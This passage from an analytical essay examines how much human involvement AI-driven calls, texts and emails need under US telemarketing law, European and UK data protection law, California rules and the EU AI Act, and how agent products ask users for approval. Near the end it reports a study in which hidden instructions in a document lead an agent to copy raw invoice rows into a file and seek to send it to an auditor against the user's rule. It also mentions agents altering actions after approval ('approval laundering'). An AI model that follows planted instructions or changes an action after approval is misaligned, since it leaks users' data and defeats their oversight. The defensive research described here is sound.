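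The consultants' concern about breadth had some merit. A clinic that uses a synthetic voice to read out "your appointment is at three" would have to disclose its use of AI if the software processed language to produce the sentence, though few patients would care. In joint comments with other consumer advocates, the privacy group EPIC (2024) argued for a narrower test, under which the special consent and disclosure requirements would depend on how likely a call is to deceive people about who is calling or whether they are speaking to a human. EPIC was worried about interactive calls and calls that use a cloned voice to misrepresent the caller.

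EPIC's test is better for phone calls because it depends on what the recipient might wrongly believe, whereas the FCC's definition depends on how the caller's software works. The AI interview would need a disclosure under either, but the clinic's one-sentence reminder would probably not need one under EPIC's test, as long as nobody could mistake it for a conversation.

Unlike the restriction on artificial voices, the FCC's proposal also covers texts. In the sales campaign, a model writes every message afresh and no voice is involved, so the February 2024 ruling doesn't protect the people who get the texts. Under the proposal, they would at least learn that they were dealing with AI, but nobody at the company would have to read the texts before they went out.

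The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. National Law Review (2026) lists the items the agency approved at its October 29, 2026 meeting, and the proposal isn't among them. The robocall proposal then open for comment dealt with other issues, such as how quickly callers must act when someone withdraws consent and whether that person should be able to stop all of a company's robocalls at once.

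### The Club for Growth petition

On August 31, 2026, while the disclosure proposal was pending, Club for Growth asked the FCC to allow noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without the recipient's prior consent. The group requested a waiver of the FCC's consent rule and an exemption from the matching part of the TCPA.

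According to Legal 500's *Political AI Apocalypse* (2026), a lawyer's hostile commentary, the group pointed out that callers may already make such calls to landlines. The commentary conceded that the petition proposed limits like those for landlines. The landline rules allow a noncommercial caller three artificial or prerecorded calls in any 30 days, according to TransNexus' *FCC issues further restrictions on robocalls*.

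Club for Growth objected to the word "robocalls". It argued that a human starts the call to the mobile phone and an AI agent then conducts an interview, according to a Reuters report on CNA. This is almost exactly the AI interview. (Reuters also attached the phrase "perfunctory human being" to the group's system, but the FCC notice quotes those words from Joe Shields's separate petition about texting.)

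Having a person start each call could help Club for Growth against a claim that it used an autodialer, but not against a claim that it used an artificial voice. In the 2024 ruling, the FCC used "robocall" for any call that involves an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice, so these calls are robocalls even if someone dials each number by hand. The exemption, as the FCC summarized it, would depend on the call's political purpose and would not require a human to dial, so other political groups might use it without hiring anyone to place the calls.

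The group's free speech argument is more serious. Its president, David McIntosh, wanted the FCC to treat political speech as it already treats calls to mobile phones about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments. It looks odd to let a machine call about a parcel but not about an election, when the Constitution so strongly protects political speech. The group also told the FCC that AI calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

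But the comparison overlooks that people who get a call about a parcel, a bank account or a doctor's appointment usually have some business with the caller, while a voter may never have heard of the group whose AI is phoning her. The restriction also leaves the group free to ask her the same questions through a live interviewer. Mehta had used similar reasoning in the soundboard case, when he upheld the FTC's rule as a limit on the manner of speech.

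Opponents concentrated on consent and deception. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, warned of a flood of AI calls that people "never agreed to receive". Consumer and civil rights groups made a similar objection. The Straits Times' *Schumer urges US regulator to reject conservative group’s bid* reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, feared campaigns would imitate their opponents' voices.

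Schumer's objection is weaker against an honest AI interviewer that says who is responsible for the call. Some state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. Gomez's objection covers honest and dishonest calls alike, because the recipient didn't ask for either. Having a human click to dial doesn't weaken either objection.

The consent rule also makes deceptive calls easier to punish. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent recorded calls that falsely told voters in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA. Under a consent rule, the agency can act against recorded calls that people hadn't agreed to, without proving that the message was false. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told the Associated Press that granting the waiver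 could weaken a major deterrent.

The FCC invited comments within days of the filing, and some observers expected a decision before the elections on November 3. But on October 20 the agency said it did not intend to propose such changes before the midterms (Cole, 2026, *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules*), and the items it approved on October 29 didn't include the petition. The October 20 statement was about timing, and the FCC does not seem to have decided the request itself. For now, a political group that wants an AI voice to interview people on their mobile phones still needs their consent.

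### Letting a person speak first

The research firm in the AI interview could have its worker stay on the line until somebody answers, say who is calling and ask whether the person is willing to talk to an AI. The AI voice would start only if the person agreed. This might add twenty seconds to each call, and it would limit how many calls one worker could start. But it would give recipients a real choice, which they don't get when the worker only clicks to dial.

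The firm would also have a reasonable defense under the TCPA. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading in *Howard*, the test is how a call begins, and this one begins with a live human voice. The calls in *Braver* were different because each opened with a recording. A court might still disagree, particularly if the FCC took the view that switching to an AI voice later brings the call under the restriction.

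In a careless version of this arrangement, which would be easy to build, the worker could say "hello, please hold" and connect the AI before the recipient replied. A court might accept this if it looked only at whether the call began with a human voice, but would reject it if it also required the recipient's agreement.

Telemarketing calls require written consent, and a spoken "yes" to a worker may not satisfy that requirement. The firm doesn't need written consent for its survey as long as the call remains only a survey. If the AI finishes its questions and then offers the recipient a discount, the firm may need a signature that it never collected.

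## Meaningful involvement in data protection and AI law

The TCPA treats a soundboard call the same way whether the worker follows every word or pays no attention. Data protection law does distinguish between the two. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and California, a company can claim that a human took part in an automated decision only if that person understood the decision and could have changed it. But these rules cover only decisions that have serious consequences for someone, and most calls and messages don't.

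### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) divides the article into three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects her to a similarly significant degree. Better Regulation's *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, which reproduces the UK's former version, lists three exceptions: a company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the law authorizes it with safeguards, or if she explicitly consents.

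A decision can still count as "solely" automated when a person formally approves it. If a bank's software refuses a loan and a clerk merely presses "confirm", the bank can't claim that the clerk's involvement changes the decision's status. European regulators took this position in guidelines known as WP251, and Spain's data protection authority does the same in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how far a human took part, and at what stage.

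Authority and competence can belong to different people. A supervisor may be free to reverse a refusal but not know how the software reached it, while the engineer who knows cannot change decisions about individual customers. Neither would qualify alone. The guidance roughly covers Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power and epistemic access but leaves out their other two, so a competent reviewer who earns a bonus for speed could still formally qualify.

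In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that had received the original complaint. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the system deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that no human assessed the cases. But Uber said that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The appeal may therefore have to settle how much those reviews contributed to the decisions.

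### When a score is the decision

In many automated decisions, one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the estimates to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* stresses the court's remark that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, it couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA wouldn't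 have had to explain it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

Verfassungsblog found it less clear that a score is a decision, and noted that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Oddly, the same score could then be a decision at a bank that follows it blindly but only information at a bank that investigates each applicant.

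For outbound contact, the judgment means that having a human make the final decision may not help a firm if she nearly always follows the software's recommendation. It also means that a firm can be responsible without contacting anyone. Suppose a vendor scores debtors by their likelihood of paying, and a collector sues everyone below a certain score. Under *SCHUFA*, the vendor may have made the decision that affects them. In the FCC's app rulings, by contrast, a company's responsibility depended heavily on who chose the recipients and decided to text them.

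"Almost all cases" isn't a workable threshold, though, and the court didn't set a percentage. A reviewer may agree with the software 98% of the time because they aren't paying attention or because the software is right that often.

### The United Kingdom's two tests

On February 5, 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behavior.

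An organization that makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement must tell that person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, to settle whether particular cases qualify. The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A working "reject" button provides that opportunity even if the worker who has it pays no attention to the decisions. Parliament could have used this wording for everyone else but chose different wording.

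The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the general test in draft guidance of March 31, 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The human should:

1. review the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
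5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organization should keep a record of what she did. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records and then decides whether to issue a warning.

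This standard is demanding. A firm that makes 10,000 decisions a day and spends five minutes reviewing each would need about 104 reviewers working eight hours a day. Many firms will prefer to admit that their decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, which UK law now usually allows. This is better than paying a few people to pretend to review the decisions. Firms still have some incentive to exaggerate the human's role, because the safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

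The consultation on the draft closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026), and the final guidance doesn't appear to have come out. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code on AI and automated decisions will probably come no earlier than 2027, and courts will have to take it into account.

### California's test

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. According to National Law Review, a human's involvement keeps technology out of this category only if she meets three requirements. She must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyze that output, together with any other relevant information. And she must have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

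The second requirement concerns what the reviewer does, so a well-trained manager with full authority fails it if she approves everything without reading it. A click-to-send worker who has 1.8 seconds per text would also fail it.

Employers who meet the test can take a tool out of these rules entirely, according to Littler, an employment law firm. Littler also warns that the rules may cover an algorithm that merely screens out job applicants who lack a certificate. The ICO's draft is narrower. In its example, a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and the software that accepts or rejects them is treated as carrying out a human's decision. An employer's fixed rule about certificates looks similar, so the same tool might count as making decisions in California but not in Britain.

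Some commenters complained that California's definition of the technology was too broad. The state's privacy agency (CPPA) disagreed in its *FSOR Appendix B*, and explained elsewhere that the requirements apply when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision. National Law Review describes these as decisions with important consequences for a person's life, opportunities or access to essential services. The regulations also exclude advertising to a consumer, so they don't cover most sales messages.

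### Articles 14 and 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 and California's rules give companies a reason to involve a human, because the rules may then not apply. By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. National Law Review notes, in discussing employment, that a system can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits.

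The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
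- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 explicitly names automation bias, which the other tests address only indirectly by requiring a real review. But reviewers who know about the bias can still be subject to it, and a designer has limited control over their workload. Article 14's duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for the systems in Annex III until December 2, 2027.

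Article 50 applies to many more calls. The provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they know by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set this duty to start on August 2, 2026; the December 2027 date concerns high-risk systems. Muse's call to the Volvo dealership would probably not have met this disclosure requirement in Europe.

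The duty doesn't depend on how much a call affects someone, so it can cover both a sales call and a call to a dentist. It is less clear whether a single email counts as an interaction. The duty also doesn't require any human involvement, so a company can tell everyone it calls that they are talking to a machine and leave the machine unsupervised.

Under another part of Article 50, organizations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A political campaign might try to use this exception for its text messages, though a message to one voter may not count as "published".

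### Whether a contact is a decision

The tests for automated decisions apply only if there is a decision. The ICO's draft defines the term broadly, as a conclusion that follows some consideration or analysis and may influence actions or engage a person's rights. An agent that studies 5,000 people and picks 200 to email has made 5,000 decisions in this sense. Click-to-send software that texts everyone on a campaign's list has probably made none, because it only carries out the campaign's choice of recipients.

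Outbound contact usually involves at least two decisions: whether to contact someone, and the decision that the message announces. When an airline texts a passenger about a canceled flight, it has decided both to cancel the flight and to send the text. A human may have made either decision, both or neither. Companies can easily have a person review the wrong one, because the reviewer sees only the message on her screen.

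#### A sales email

In the sales campaign, the agent decides whom to email by evaluating information about each prospect. No human reviews those choices, and the manager approves the campaign too early for that to count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft, so the decisions are solely automated. But they have no legal effect, and someone who gets an unwanted email about accounting software can delete it. The ICO's closest example is a video service that recommends programs based on a viewer's history, which is solely automated but usually doesn't affect the viewer significantly.

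Some sales messages have larger effects. The ICO's list of areas where a decision may be significant includes creditworthiness, discriminatory offers and using profiling to nudge teenagers toward unhealthy eating. An agent that finds people with gambling problems and emails them free bets would likely affect them more than a video recommendation would. Under the draft, an organization that profiles people at scale should apply the safeguards to all of its decisions if it can't confidently tell which people it would affect significantly.

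The ICO uses a system that sets credit limits as an example of processing without meaningful human involvement, since nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges it. If a bank emailed customers to tell them that such a system had approved a higher limit, letting the marketing department veto the email would not make the human involvement meaningful, because the relevant decision is about the limit.

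The people most affected by an agent's choice of recipients may be those it never contacts. Suppose a recruiter's agent ranks 500 candidates and invites ten to apply. A human could carefully approve all ten invitations, but the other 490 candidates may have lost a chance at a job without anyone looking at their records. Recruitment is on the ICO's list, so excluding them could be a significant decision. Rules that require approval before the agent sends a message would not cover that decision.

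These definitions therefore don't require the sender of an ordinary sales email to involve a human who understands the agent's choices. Separate privacy rules may still require the recipient's consent, and other parts of data protection law apply to the use of her address.

#### A debt collection call

If an AI agent calls a woman who has missed two loan payments, the decision to call her is unlikely to be significant by itself, since she already owed the money. Repeated calls might be significant if they affected her behavior enough, for example by pressuring her to pay this debt instead of her rent.

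The agent makes a much clearer decision if she asks to pay in installments and it says no. The refusal directly affects her finances, and the agent makes it within a second or two, without a human. Having a supervisor listen to recordings the next day wouldn't fix this, because the ICO wants human involvement before the organization applies a decision to someone. The lender could have the agent collect the facts and pass them to a worker who decides. Or it could let the agent refuse and provide the UK's safeguards, including a human she can complain to.

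The second option becomes harder if she explains that she missed the payments because she was in hospital. Health information is sensitive data, and under the new UK rules an organization can't base a solely automated significant decision even partly on such data unless a further condition holds, such as her explicit consent. An agent that considers her illness may therefore need a human involved. The lender may be able to avoid this by building an agent that ignores her illness and applies the usual criteria, so a rule meant to protect people like her could give it a reason to do so.

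Under *SCHUFA*, having a worker handle the call doesn't make the decision human if she refuses installments whenever the vendor's score is low.

#### A notice that stops a benefit

A government agency texts a man to say that his housing benefit will end. Stopping the benefit clearly has a legal effect, and he could lose his home. Whether this was an automated decision depends on how the agency reached it, before anyone wrote the text.

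In one version, a caseworker studies his file, considers what he has told her and decides to stop the payments. An AI agent then writes the notice and sends it without any human seeing it. The decision still has meaningful human involvement. In another version, software decides that he is no longer eligible, and a clerk carefully reads the notice, corrects a spelling mistake and presses "send". She controlled the message but had no part in the decision. If she could withhold the notice but not stop the decision, withholding it would only mean that his money stopped without warning.

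The agency still has good reason to check the first version's notices. An agent might give the wrong date, or tell a man that his benefit has ended when the caseworker had decided to continue it. He could then give up his flat because of a decision nobody made. Article 22 is poorly suited to that mistake, though the GDPR's separate accuracy requirement may help.

Sending a notice can have a legal effect of its own. If the time limit for an appeal starts when the notice goes out, the choice of when to send it affects the recipient's rights. An agent that picks the date by analyzing the recipient's file may then be making a second automated decision.

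Article 14 of the AI Act will apply from December 2027 to the high-risk system that assesses his eligibility. It probably won't apply to a separate program that only writes the notice.

### Agents that combine the steps

The separation works best when different people or programs make the two decisions. An AI agent may check the man's records, decide that he isn't eligible, stop the payment, write the notice and answer his angry reply, all in one run. In October 2026 the ICO told organizations to assess an agent's whole workflow, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Several small decisions can together have a significant effect, and a human who contributes at one point in the chain may not be meaningfully involved. An agency can't make human involvement meaningful by having someone approve only the answer to the man's reply, because he lost his benefit when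 the agent decided he wasn't eligible.

The table applies the approach in the ICO's draft to the five arrangements. The entries are judgments, and the last column assumes for the sake of argument that the decision is significant.

| Arrangement | Does software make a decision about a person? | Is it likely to be significant? | Would the human's part be meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | Not in choosing whom to call, possibly in evaluating answers | Not in an ordinary survey | No, because the worker acts before there are any answers |
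| Click-to-send texting | No, because the campaign supplies the list | No | No, because she has no time to review anything |
| Soundboard call | Usually not, because the worker chooses the replies | Depends on what the call offers | Yes, if she can change the outcome |
| Dentist errand | Yes, if it evaluates individual dentists | No | No, because the user doesn't know about the calls |
| Sales campaign | Yes, when the agent evaluates prospects | Rarely | No, because the manager approves the campaign before the agent chooses anyone |

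The human's part would fail the test in four of the five arrangements, but the test usually doesn't apply because the effects are too small. This threshold is defensible, because requiring a trained reviewer for every dental appointment would create a lot of work for little benefit, and people would stop reading the requests. However, the test applies to each contact separately, so an agent that sends a million trivial messages may waste a great deal of people's time without making a significant decision about anyone.

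Users of personal assistants are also unlikely to meet the ICO's criteria for a reviewer. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, members of the public probably lack the knowledge to deal with problems in agents that work at speeds or on tasks they may not understand, and suppliers bear more of the responsibility. The man who wanted his dental appointment sorted out has the authority to stop his agent, but nobody has trained him to foresee what it will do.

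Other data protection rules still apply to the errand. According to Legal 500, the ICO's position is that a user's instruction doesn't provide a lawful basis for everything an agent then does with personal data. An agent's ability to find a new use for information doesn't make that use compatible with the original purpose either. If the man told his agent about his toothache to find a painkiller, the developer can't assume that the agent may repeat this to three clinics. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that seeks access to someone's contacts to send invitations. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

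## The timing of human intervention

A sales manager might approve a campaign before the agent has chosen whom to contact, and a clerk might correct a benefit notice after software has already stopped the payments. Both may be careful, but their care does little good at those points. US courts that looked for human intervention in texting mostly asked whether someone acted as the number was dialed. People can also intervene earlier or later to prevent bad messages and calls.

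| When a person acts | What she can know | What she can still change | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the agent | Its tools and rules, but no recipient or message | What the agent will ever be able to do | Engineering time, and some harmless contacts that strict rules block |
| Approving a campaign | The purpose, the kind of recipient, perhaps some sample messages | Whether it runs, for how long and within what limits | Minutes or hours, once |
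| Approving each message | The exact text and recipient, if the screen shows them | That message | Her attention, for every message |
| During a delay before delivery | The same, plus anything that turns up in the meantime | Any message still waiting | Slower messages, and someone to look at them |
| Supervising a call live | What both sides are saying | Whether the call continues | One person's attention for the whole call |
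| Taking over a conversation | The conversation so far | Everything the recipient hears from then on | Someone who is free and can step in at once |
| Reviewing afterward | What happened, and how the recipient reacted | Later contacts | Her time, and the harm already done |

The later a person intervenes, the more they usually know and the less they can change. A designer can stop an agent from ever texting at night but doesn't know whom it will text. Someone who reads the replies a day later knows who was upset but can only apologize. Nobody can take back a delivered message, so review afterward protects only later recipients, and its value depends on how many are left. A manager who stops a campaign of 10,000 emails after complaints about the first 50 spares 9,950 people. But if an agent calls three dental clinics and its user finds out after all three have answered, the review spares none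 of them.

A delay before sending gives people a little longer to stop a message. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can undo it, which works because people often notice a mistake just after they click. This helps an agent's user less, because they may not be looking at the screen. A longer delay would suit a campaign better. If the agent's emails wait in a queue for an hour, the manager can read fifty of them together and notice that twelve promise the same nonexistent discount. Without a delay, she may have only a stop button. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, a guide to its assistant Work, tells users that they can try to interrupt a running action but should consider it done if it has already reached the outside system.

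Phone calls have no queue where a supervisor can review the agent's words before the other person hears them. She can listen live, but she has to hear everything to be much use, and the FTC's experience with soundboards shows how quickly employers give one worker several calls at once. Taking over a call is more useful than hanging up because she can correct the agent's mistake with the person who heard it. Call for Me lets users take over, but a user who has to follow the live transcript of a call to his dentist saves little effort beyond the talking.

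### Five roles for the user

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the role the user plays. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without the user's involvement. The five user roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

For a sales email, an operator plans and writes the message herself, and the agent suggests a phrase when she wants one. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, perhaps by having it research the customer, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant lets the agent plan and write but gives it advice, such as which customers matter most. She may be unable to edit the draft directly and have to ask the agent to change it. An approver accepts or rejects what the agent proposes, and an observer watches the agent work.

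According to the essay, developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, which doesn't simply follow from how capable the agent is. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. So a company whose agent emails strangers without asking its user can't blame the agent's capability, because the company could have required the same agent to ask first.

The roles are a weaker guide to control than they seem. The sales manager is an approver for one afternoon and at most an observer after that. The man with the dentist errand isn't even an observer, because he doesn't know there is anything to observe. The essay gives the recipient no role, and it allows an agent's user to be another AI agent, so a system could have an "approver" at every step with no human in any role.

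### How current products ask for approval

OpenAI has tried several ways of dividing decisions between the agent and the user. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, the agent asked the user to confirm high-impact actions, required supervision on certain sites through a "watch mode", and refused some tasks altogether. At launch, sending an email required "active supervision" and the agent would refuse a bank transfer, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*. OpenAI also advised users to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", and a request like "Sort out my dentist appointment" is also open-ended.

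ChatGPT now relies mostly on permission settings and approval cards. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review, since they can affect other services, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. For a user with a personal account, the process is roughly this:

1. He connects his email account and chooses a permission level. ChatGPT can ask before doing anything, read without asking, or carry out low-risk actions without asking. Some apps also let him allow everything.
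2. He asks for an email.
3. If the setting requires it, ChatGPT shows him a card with the app and the proposed action.
4. He declines, allows this one action or, where ChatGPT offers the choice, allows later ones as well.

A reporter went through these last steps in TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. He opened "Details" to read the exact email, clicked "Allow", and received it seconds later, though ChatGPT had failed to send an attachment. A user in a hurry could presumably click "Allow" without opening "Details".

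Mistral's assistant also stops before it sends anything. The user can continue, decline or choose "Always allow", and Mistral tells users to check the recipients, subject and content first. But "Always allow" applies to a function, such as sending email, for the rest of the session. Someone who chooses it for a harmless note to a colleague also approves any email the assistant sends to customers later in that session.

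Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two ways to ask for a person's input before an action. With user confirmation, the person approves or rejects the action as proposed. With return of control, the agent hands the action back, and the person can change its details or add information before it happens. In the dentist errand, confirmation would let the man approve or cancel the calls, while return of control would let him remove two clinics and add "Tuesday's check-up" to the call to the third. Return of control takes longer, but it lets him correct a misunderstanding instead of just stopping the calls.

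Asking users to approve every action would make them click without reading, so many systems use rules to decide when to ask. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this an "approval gate". The software first blocks anything that a "deny" rule covers, then allows anything that an "allow" rule covers, and sends the rest to a human. The order matters because an action can fall under both kinds of rule. For example, if a company denies messages to people who have opted out and allows messages to existing customers, applying the "allow" rule first would let through a message to a customer who had opted out.

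Huang and Zhou sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. A delivered message can't be undone, so for outbound contact the sorting depends almost entirely on the possible damage. A designer might allow replies to colleagues, require approval for first emails to strangers and block calls after nine in the evening. Huang and Zhou warn that categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

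Products that place calls require less user approval. To have Google check whether local shops have a toy in stock, the user answers a few questions about the toy and chooses whether to get the summary by text or email. Google then calls the relevant businesses. Its instructions include no step for approving the list of shops or what the AI will say to them. CALL-E is stricter because its calls follow a plan the user has approved.

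The simplest calling feature leaves the user much more control. Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* explains that Gemini can call a contact or a business through the phone's own calling app. Unlike in an AI interview, the user does the talking after the software dials.

### When the message changes after approval

Suppose a manager approves an email that offers Ana Silva 10% off. Before it goes out, the agent reads a new price list and changes the figure to 15%, or it finds a second Ana Silva in the address book and addresses the email to her instead. If the software recorded only that the manager approved "send email", it will send the changed email and log it as approved, even though the manager never saw that version.

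*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each approval to one exact action. The screen should show the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate record because the agent's own description may be wrong. If any of these changes after the review, the system should check again. The paper cites research on "approval laundering", which shows that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

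A developer can enforce this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if even one character does. The software computes the code when the manager approves the email and again just before sending it, and prompts her to approve it again if the two codes differ. The code has to cover the address, the text and the contents of any attachment, not just its file name, because the agent could replace the contents and keep the name.

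Requiring a message to match the approved text exactly doesn't solve every problem. "Your appointment is tomorrow" becomes false if the agent sends it two days late, so approvals should expire. Each approval should also cover only one sending, or an agent that retries after an error could deliver the same email five times. A link in an approved email may lead to a page that somebody rewrites later. The manager also has to review the message again whenever the agent corrects a typo, though that seems a small inconvenience for an accurate log of what the manager approved.

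### When harmless messages add up to harm

One polite reminder about a debt is harmless, but eight in a week may be harassment. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) mentions a US rule that presumes harassment if a debt collector places more than seven calls within seven consecutive days. A supervisor who reads only the script of the eighth call before approving it cannot know that she should refuse.

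Software can count calls more reliably than a supervisor, so a limit is better built into the agent than enforced by a person at the approval screen. A limit on attempts would also have stopped the bot that kept phoning to cancel a streaming subscription. The limit should count contacts per recipient, across all of a company's agents. If the company's sales, billing and survey agents each contact the same woman three times in a week, she hears from the company nine times even though no single agent has contacted her often.

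A sequence of harmless steps can also disclose a secret, a problem Hossain and colleagues studied. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document the agent reads lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

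The Cumulative Consent Ledger records what the agent does and tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of every file the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied from only one of them. The system may therefore treat some harmless files as sensitive, but it shouldn't lose track of secret information. Before the agent sends anything, the system compares this record with the user's original restriction. The approval screen quotes the restriction, shows the exact action, and explains in one statement where the attachment came from and where it would go, for example from raw invoice rows to an auditor. The user then decides whether to approve the action.

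Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
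| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The estimated reduction in unsafe approvals, after adjustment, was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the new screen did no better than the log, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, though they saw far more unsafe requests than an ordinary user would.

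The same monitor did much better when it blocked actions without asking anyone. In 120 test runs with malicious content, one small AI model carried out unsafe actions in 52 runs without the monitor and 6 with it. For a second model, the numbers were 58 and 7. Each model completed more than 100 legitimate tasks without the monitor and 4 fewer with it. Without its memory of earlier steps, the monitor detected 16 of the 80 violations that depended on those steps, down from 69. A person who approves messages one at a time, without seeing their history, has a similar disadvantage.

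Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block the violations it can recognize and send people the cases where it lacks evidence. This seems sensible for protecting secrets, but the monitor checks the agent's conduct against the user's restrictions, so it wouldn't help a stranger whom the user is willing to bother. To protect the stranger, the developer or the law would have to add a restriction that the user never asked for.

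### When nobody can read the words beforehand

An AI phone call normally has no text to approve in advance. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues avoid this problem with a voice agent that calls people in Thailand about debts and can speak only sentences the client has already approved.

The design is essentially a soundboard with a model, instead of a worker, choosing the clips. When the debtor says something, the model either uses a tool, for instance to look up the account, or chooses one or more sentences by number from a catalogue. Other software finds each sentence, fills in details such as the amount from the client's records, and speaks it. One representative catalogue has 57 entries. A compliance officer could take a few minutes before the agent's first call to read every sentence it would ever use.

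The catalogue alone can't make a call lawful, because the choice and order of sentences also matter. Under Thai law, a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may not reveal the debt. A sentence stating the amount owed is therefore required when the debtor answers but illegal when her brother does. The system lets the client require some steps before others, so that the agent can't look up the account until the person has confirmed her name. But software could check only 8 of the 35 rules in the representative procedure, and the other 27 were written instructions that the model was supposed to follow.

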